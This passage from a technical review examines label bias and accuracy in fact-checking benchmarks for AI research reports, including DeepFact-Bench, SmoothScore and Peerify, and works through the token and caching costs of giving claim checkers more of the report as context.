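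This could inflate the result in two ways. A persuasive but wrong explanation could lead an expert to change a correct label. If an expert and DeepFact-Eval made the same mistake, no disagreement would trigger an audit, so a baseline with the right answer would be marked wrong.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes the same problem in AI systems that improve themselves. If a biased judge guides a system's development, a later audit can inherit some of the bias. The paper calls the inherited share *λ*, which is 0 if the auditor's errors are unrelated to the judge's bias and 1 if the auditor is the same judge used in the same way. The audit misstates the system's improvement by *λ* times the change in bias. The auditors in DeepFact-Bench were people, so *λ* should be well below 1, but it is probably above 0 because they read DeepFact-Eval's arguments before deciding.

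Several safeguards limit the problem. The experts did not know how good each challenger was, and their instructions warned that both the challenger's verdicts and their own could be wrong. Their pay depended on passing a check against the micro-gold claims. The known answers also show how they responded to good and bad advice in the first audit round:

| Before the audit | Claims | What the experts did |
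|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, challenger right | 40 | Corrected 32 |
| Expert right, challenger wrong | 23 | Kept the right answer on 19 |
| Both right | 64 | Kept all 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | Corrected none |

The experts were not just copying the challenger. But the last row confirms that auditing does little about shared mistakes. The challenger in that round was also SmolAgents, and experts might find DeepFact-Eval's longer, better-researched explanations harder to reject when they are wrong.

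We can roughly estimate how biased the labels would have to be to erase DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher, which is 14.3 points, or 89 sentences. Correcting a label that wrongly favoured DeepFact-Eval would take one sentence from its total and add one to GPT-Researcher's, so about 45 such labels would erase the lead. If the experts' final error rate on micro-gold claims, 9.1%, applied to the whole test set, about 57 labels would be wrong, and roughly four in five of them would have to favour DeepFact-Eval over GPT-Researcher to erase the lead.

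That is possible but unlikely. For VeriScore, it would take about 96 wrong labels, more than the total expected at that rate. Biased labels could therefore explain part of DeepFact-Eval's lead, but probably not most of its gap with VeriScore.

DeepFact-Eval reached 81.5% accuracy when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had never acted as a challenger, compared with 83.4% on GPT-4.1 and 87.2% on GPT-5. The labels therefore do not seem to depend much on behaviour particular to OpenAI's models, though they could still be biased towards the agent's general method, which was the same in all three runs. Accuracy fell to 72.5% with Qwen3 32B, a much smaller open model.

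About a month after the audits, the experts reviewed the benchmark again. Their new verdicts matched their earlier ones 92.7% of the time, and they agreed with the known answer for 142 of the 143 micro-gold claims. The 92.7% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the experts could see all the challengers' verdicts during the review.

Huang and colleagues plan to use agents as the main auditors in future versions of the benchmark, with experts rechecking the labels once changes exceed 5% of it. They found that an agent auditing another agent's answers did better on micro-gold claims than the audited agent did alone. The audits worked about equally well whether the stronger agent was the auditor or the agent being audited, which suggests that the available evidence limited the result more than the auditor's skill did.

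### Results on labels from other teams

Other researchers labelled SciFact, ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench without input from DeepFact-Eval. SciFact contains scientific claims based on sentences that cite research papers, while ExpertQA and Factcheck-Bench contain statements from AI-written answers. The third column shows how often DeepFact-Eval agreed with the original labels. The last column shows its estimated accuracy after a review of the disagreements.

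| Dataset | Statements tested | Agreement with original labels | Estimate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 55.0% | – |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 82.0% | 93.0% |

DeepFact-Eval disagreed with SciFact's labels in 29 cases. In 12, the evidence supplied with the dataset did not justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported, but the evidence covered only common variants of the gene, and a rare variant is known to raise the risk. For the other 17, experts compared the explanations for the two verdicts without knowing which was DeepFact-Eval's. They could decide only ten cases and preferred DeepFact-Eval in four of them. The estimate of 94.7% applies this 40% rate to all 17 cases.

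The low agreement on ExpertQA is harder to interpret, since the sampled statements were split evenly between the two labels and guessing would give 50%. Some of the 90 disagreements were about sentences that nobody could verify, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down a question. Experts who did not see either verdict reassessed 30 of the other disagreements and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. This suggests that many of the original labels were unreliable, although the dataset does not include the annotators' reasons.

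The researchers judged that 32 of the 36 disagreements on Factcheck-Bench probably came from problems with the labels. Those counts would put accuracy at 98%, so the published estimate of 93.0% may leave some cases unresolved.

All the revised estimates may be too high, because the reviewers examined only the verdicts that differed from the original labels. Some of the verdicts that matched may have been wrong too, but the review could only raise DeepFact-Eval's measured accuracy, never lower it. The unrevised figures for SciFact and Factcheck-Bench are still good evidence that the agent performs well against labels it did not influence.

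SciFact's claims do not come from a long report, so DeepFact-Eval's accuracy there must come from its searches, its reading of documents and its judgement rather than from report context. The same abilities presumably account for a good part of its score on DeepFact-Bench, but it is unclear how much, because the paper gives no results for VeriScore or the other baselines on these three datasets.

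### Later work

No other team appears to have published scores on DeepFact-Bench by late 2026, so there are no independent results for newer models or for checkers with different amounts of report context. Because the labels can change, later comparisons would need to use the same version of the benchmark or rescore the older programs.

Later work has questioned whether labeling claims only as "supported" or "unsupported" is enough for research reports. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. The claim that reinforcement learning is the most promising approach to scheduling has the same problem. DeepFact-Bench can mark it as unsupported but does not measure how far it goes beyond the evidence.

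Their program, SmoothScore, extracts a report's main conclusions and gathers the documents cited anywhere in the report. One agent looks for passages that support a conclusion, and another looks for passages that limit or contradict it. A judge then compares the conclusion with both sets of passages and rates the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. In tests of seven systems on four sets of questions, at least 22% of the conclusions from every system scored 3 or higher, a level that Singha Roy and colleagues regard as materially misleading. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%.

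SmoothScore uses the full report to decide which conclusions and documents to examine, but its judge receives only the user's question, the conclusion and the evidence. If a report states a conclusion firmly in one section and gives its limits in another, the judge receives those limits only if the extractor included them in the claim.

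## What reading more of the report costs in money and in errors

Most of the 517,000 input tokens that DeepFact-Eval uses per sentence come from outside sources, so that total overstates the cost of whole-report context. Reading the report itself costs between a few cents and a few dollars, depending mainly on how many calls a program makes and whether the provider charges full price for repeated text.

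### Counting the tokens

Model providers charge for the text a program sends (input tokens) and the text the model writes (output tokens). Suppose a report has *S* sentences and *T* tokens, the extraction instructions take *p* tokens, and a narrow window takes *w* tokens. A program can send the window once per sentence, the full report once per sentence, or the full report once per batch of *B* sentences.

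The table gives the input for a report of 200 sentences and 6,000 tokens, with 1,000 tokens of instructions, a window of 150 tokens and batches of 20.

| Method | Formula | Input tokens | Cost at $2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow window per sentence | *S*(*p* + *w*) | 230,000 | $0.46 |
| Full report per sentence | *S*(*p* + *T*) | 1,400,000 | $2.80 |
| Full report per batch | (*S*/*B*)(*p* + *T*) | 70,000 | $0.14 |

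The batched method is the cheapest because it makes 10 calls instead of 200, even though every call includes the full report. Most of the narrow method's cost comes from repeating the instructions, which account for 200,000 of its 230,000 tokens.

Batching the full report costs less than the narrow method whenever:

*B* > (*p* + *T*) / (*p* + *w*)

Here the right-hand side is 7,000 / 1,150, or about 6.1, so batches of seven are enough to make the full report cheaper. With batches of 20, it stays cheaper until the report reaches 22,000 tokens, more than twice the average length of the Gemini reports that Fan and colleagues collected.

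The saving comes from batching rather than from the longer context, and narrow windows can be batched too. A program could send 20 target sentences at a time, along with the three sentences before them and the one after. At 30 tokens per sentence, checking the whole report this way would take 17,200 input tokens and cost about 3 cents. Using the full report as context would cost about 11 cents more.

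Output costs extra. Writing 300 claims of 30 tokens each takes 9,000 tokens, which cost 9 cents at $10 per million. This cost is about the same for every method, but reasoning can change the comparison because providers bill it as output. If a model used 1,000 tokens for reasoning in each call, that would add $2.00 over 200 calls but only 10 cents over 10 calls, although the model might need to reason for longer about a batch.

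### Current prices and prompt caching

A price of $2 per million input tokens is realistic for late 2026. Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed that price for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in November, and OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Sol in late September. Both models cost $10 per million output tokens. Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, rising to $1.50 in January 2027.

The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of method. Sending the full report for every sentence would cost 14 cents with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and $14 with GPT-6 Astra.

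Prompt caching makes repeated text much cheaper. The provider stores the beginning of a prompt after processing it, then charges a reduced rate when a later prompt starts with the same text. On Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each reuse costs 0.05 times that price. GPT-6 Sol has the same storage rate but charges 0.1 times the normal price for reuse. If *k* calls share *n* tokens and *r* is the reuse rate, the shared text costs as much as this number of ordinary tokens:

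*n*(1.25 + *r*(*k* − 1))

For 200 calls to Sonnet 5.5 that share 7,000 tokens of instructions and report text, this gives 7,000 × 11.2 = 78,400 tokens instead of 1.4 million.

| Method | No caching | Sonnet 5.5 with caching | GPT-6 Sol with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow window per sentence | $0.46 | $0.08 | $0.10 |
| Full report per sentence | $2.80 | $0.16 | $0.30 |
| Full report per batch | $0.14 | $0.02 | $0.03 |

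The narrow method benefits less from caching because its calls share only the instructions. The figures also assume the provider will cache a text as short as 1,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list also includes a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with a reuse rate of 0.05. Google charges for storage by the hour, but storing 7,000 tokens on Gemini 3.8 Flash for an hour costs less than half a cent.

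A program gets these savings only if it puts the instructions and the report first and names the target sentence at the end. VeriScore's format puts markers around the target within the text, so each prompt would differ from the first marker onwards and the cache could not cover the rest of the report. The first call also has to store the text before the others start.

Caching weakens the financial case for large batches. DEER's extractor found slightly fewer claims with batches of 20 than with batches of 10. A designer worried about such losses could pay 16 cents to send the full report once for every sentence. Anthropic halves its prices for jobs that do not need an immediate answer, and customers can combine this discount with caching.

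### Evidence makes up most of the bill

DeepFact-Eval shows that report context adds little cost when a checker also reads full documents. The table applies the prices that Huang and colleagues measured to a report with 200 claims, treating each claim as one sentence. The last column assumes that the agent reads a 6,000-token report once for each sentence or group.

| Sentences checked together | Cost per sentence | Cost for 200 | Input tokens for 200 | Report's share of input |
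|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.16 | $232 | 103.4 million | 1.2% |
| 5 | $0.30 | $60 | 26.3 million | 0.9% |
| 10 | $0.21 | $42 | 18.7 million | 0.6% |

An agent usually makes several calls for each verdict and may include the report in more than one. Even if DeepFact-Eval sent the report ten times per sentence, the report would make up only about 12% of the input. Removing it would therefore save much less than checking sentences in groups, although grouping made the agent miss more unsupported sentences.

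The token counts probably understate how much text the models processed. DeepFact-Eval summarises documents with GPT-4.1 mini, which cost a fifth as much as GPT-4.1. Huang and colleagues converted GPT-4.1 mini usage into GPT-4.1 equivalents to estimate costs. The published token counts seem to include this conversion, because multiplying them by GPT-4.1's prices gives $1.18 per sentence, almost exactly the published cost.

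A current version might be cheaper. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens, while GPT-4.1 mini cost $0.40 in December 2025. GPT-6 Sol costs $2, the same as GPT-4.1 did then. The saving would therefore depend on how much of the work the cheaper model does, which Huang and colleagues do not report.

Searches can also cost more than reading the report. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the tokens in the results. One search for each of 200 claims would cost $2.00, over four times as much as extraction with a narrow window. DeepFact-Eval can send ten queries per sentence, which would cost $20 for 200 sentences. Its published costs cover only tokens.

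A checker that reads less evidence can be far cheaper, even with whole-report context. DEER's verifier reads only short passages and never searches the web. Han and colleagues put the cost of DEER's entire evaluation, including grading the report's quality, at $0.50 to $1.00 per report.

### How a longer input can cause errors

The errors caused by reading more of the report may matter more than the extra cost. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and several documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was near the start or end of the input and worse when it was in the middle. Those models are long outdated, so we can't infer much about current ones from the size of the effect.

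In the invented report on a relapsing illness, the details that sentence 40 needs are in sentences 12 and 31. A model with the full text could overlook either one, or choose the wrong drug, since a review of treatments might name a dozen. A clear claim about the wrong drug is harder to catch than a vague one such as "A drug halved relapses", which a narrow window would more likely produce and a careful verifier could reject as unclear.

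The closest recent measurements concern how much evidence the model is given. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could check claims against a research paper when given either the whole manuscript or ten passages chosen by a search program. The whole manuscript took about 21,100 tokens per claim, compared with about 2,200 for the passages.

One of their tests used 500 claims taken from the manuscripts, so every claim was supported and the researchers knew which paragraph it came from. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted. The middle column is for a search based on meaning, with a second model reranking the results.

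| Model | Only the source paragraph | Ten retrieved passages | Whole manuscript |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.8% | 90.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.8% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 84.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 81.4% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 75.3% |

Comparing the first and last columns is most useful because the whole manuscript also contains the source paragraph. Adding the rest of the paper lowered accuracy by 6 to 25 points. The comparison is less exact for Qwen2.5-7B because nine manuscripts were too long for the model.

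Every model did better with the ten passages than with the whole manuscript, even though the passages included the claim's source section only about half the time. Papers often repeat their main points, so another passage may have supported the claim. The models may also have accepted some claims merely because a passage was similar to the claim.

This test cannot distinguish better judgement from greater leniency, since a program that accepted everything would score 100%. A model with the whole paper might also find a qualification elsewhere and choose "partially supported". The test would count that as an error even if it was reasonable.

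Claims from real peer reviews give a less clear result. Two language models labelled 800 of these claims by reading the manuscripts, and a person settled disagreements. On this set, the same search method beat the whole manuscript by 3 to 21 points. But 45% of the claims were labelled "not determined", which a model will probably choose more often when it sees less of a paper. The average F1 across the four labels, which gives the common label less influence, also favoured passages for all five models. For o4-mini, it rose from 41.6% with the whole manuscript to 45.4% with the best search method.

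On 300 claims labelled by people, neither approach was consistently better, and no model scored above 38% when given the whole manuscript. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 36%. The human labels closely match labels based on the authors' replies to their reviewers, and the models did not see those replies, so the low scores are weak evidence about the effect of input length.

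The five models are also small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025, and the two weakest lost the most accuracy on some tests. Stronger current models may handle long inputs better.

Retrieving ten passages from the report is also a poor substitute for reading all of it, because the checker would need to know the missing context to search for it. Retrieval works well for evidence when the claim names its subject. But a search of the relapse report for "The drug halved relapses in this group" might find other passages about relapses and miss sentence 12, which describes the patients without mentioning the drug or its effect.

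Caching can also make whole manuscripts cheaper than passages as evidence, if enough claims are about the same manuscript. At $2 per million tokens, checking 200 claims would cost about $8.40 with whole manuscripts and 87 cents with passages. If all 200 claims were about the same manuscript, caching it on Sonnet 5.5 would reduce the $8.40 to about 47 cents. The whole manuscript becomes cheaper than uncached passages at about 23 claims. Most sources in a deep research report support far fewer, so passages will usually still be cheaper.

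### Choosing the length of a passage

Evidence passages can also be too short. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked claims from research agents' final reports and from the notes the agents made while working. Their program divides each source into chunks, selects the five most relevant and compares them with the claim.

To choose a chunk length, Zhan and colleagues tested chunks of 1 to 20 sentences on part of FEVER, a set of short claims checked against Wikipedia. Chunks of fewer than five sentences did worse, probably because they cut off necessary context. Accuracy levelled off after 13 sentences, peaked at 94.3% with 15 and then dipped slightly, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to irrelevant text.

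The dip is weak evidence against long inputs because the longest chunk was only 20 sentences and FEVER's claims are much simpler than those in research reports.

### Using a cheap model first

Verification costs far more than extraction, so a checker can save more by using an expensive model for fewer claims than by cutting report context. Zhan and colleagues first send each claim to a small entailment model, which estimates whether a passage implies the claim. They mark the claim as supported if the model's confidence in that implication exceeds 99%, and send all other claims to a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

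If the small model costs *a* per claim, the large one costs *b*, and the small model settles a share *q* of the claims, the average cost is:

*a* + (1 − *q*)*b*

The small model settled about 40% of the claims in tests on FEVER and on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. The two models together were correct on 94.0% of FEVER claims and 86.2% of SciFact-Open claims, compared with 93.3% and 85.9% for the large model alone. These differences amount to about five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open, so the combination saved money without clearly changing accuracy.

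The small model can only accept claims, so every mistake it makes lets an unsupported claim through, a risk the averages don't show. Above the 99% threshold, it was wrong on 4 of 261 FEVER claims and 11 of 111 SciFact-Open claims. The scientific result is probably the better guide to research reports, partly because the model's name indicates that it was trained on FEVER. Lowering the threshold would let more errors through, since accuracy on the scientific claims fell to 71% at confidence levels between 95% and 99%.

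The small model may also settle fewer claims in a real report. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested three similar entailment models on the 500 supported claims from manuscripts. With the best search method for each, the models accepted 7%, 29% and 51% of the claims. They can read only 512 tokens at a time, so they often missed part of the evidence. Zhan and colleagues' model had more varied training, but it could have the same difficulty with long or technical passages.

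If a small model could reliably settle 40% of 200 claims before they reached DeepFact-Eval, the bill would fall by about $93, minus the cost of finding passages for the small model. Similarly, a checker could start with a narrow window of the report and send the full report only for unclear sentences, but this could save only a few cents once caching is in place.

Restoring missing context before verification also matters more when a cheap, small model checks claims first. If a vague claim such as "The drug halved relapses in this group" matched a passage about another drug, the small model could accept it with high confidence, and the program would never send it to the larger model.
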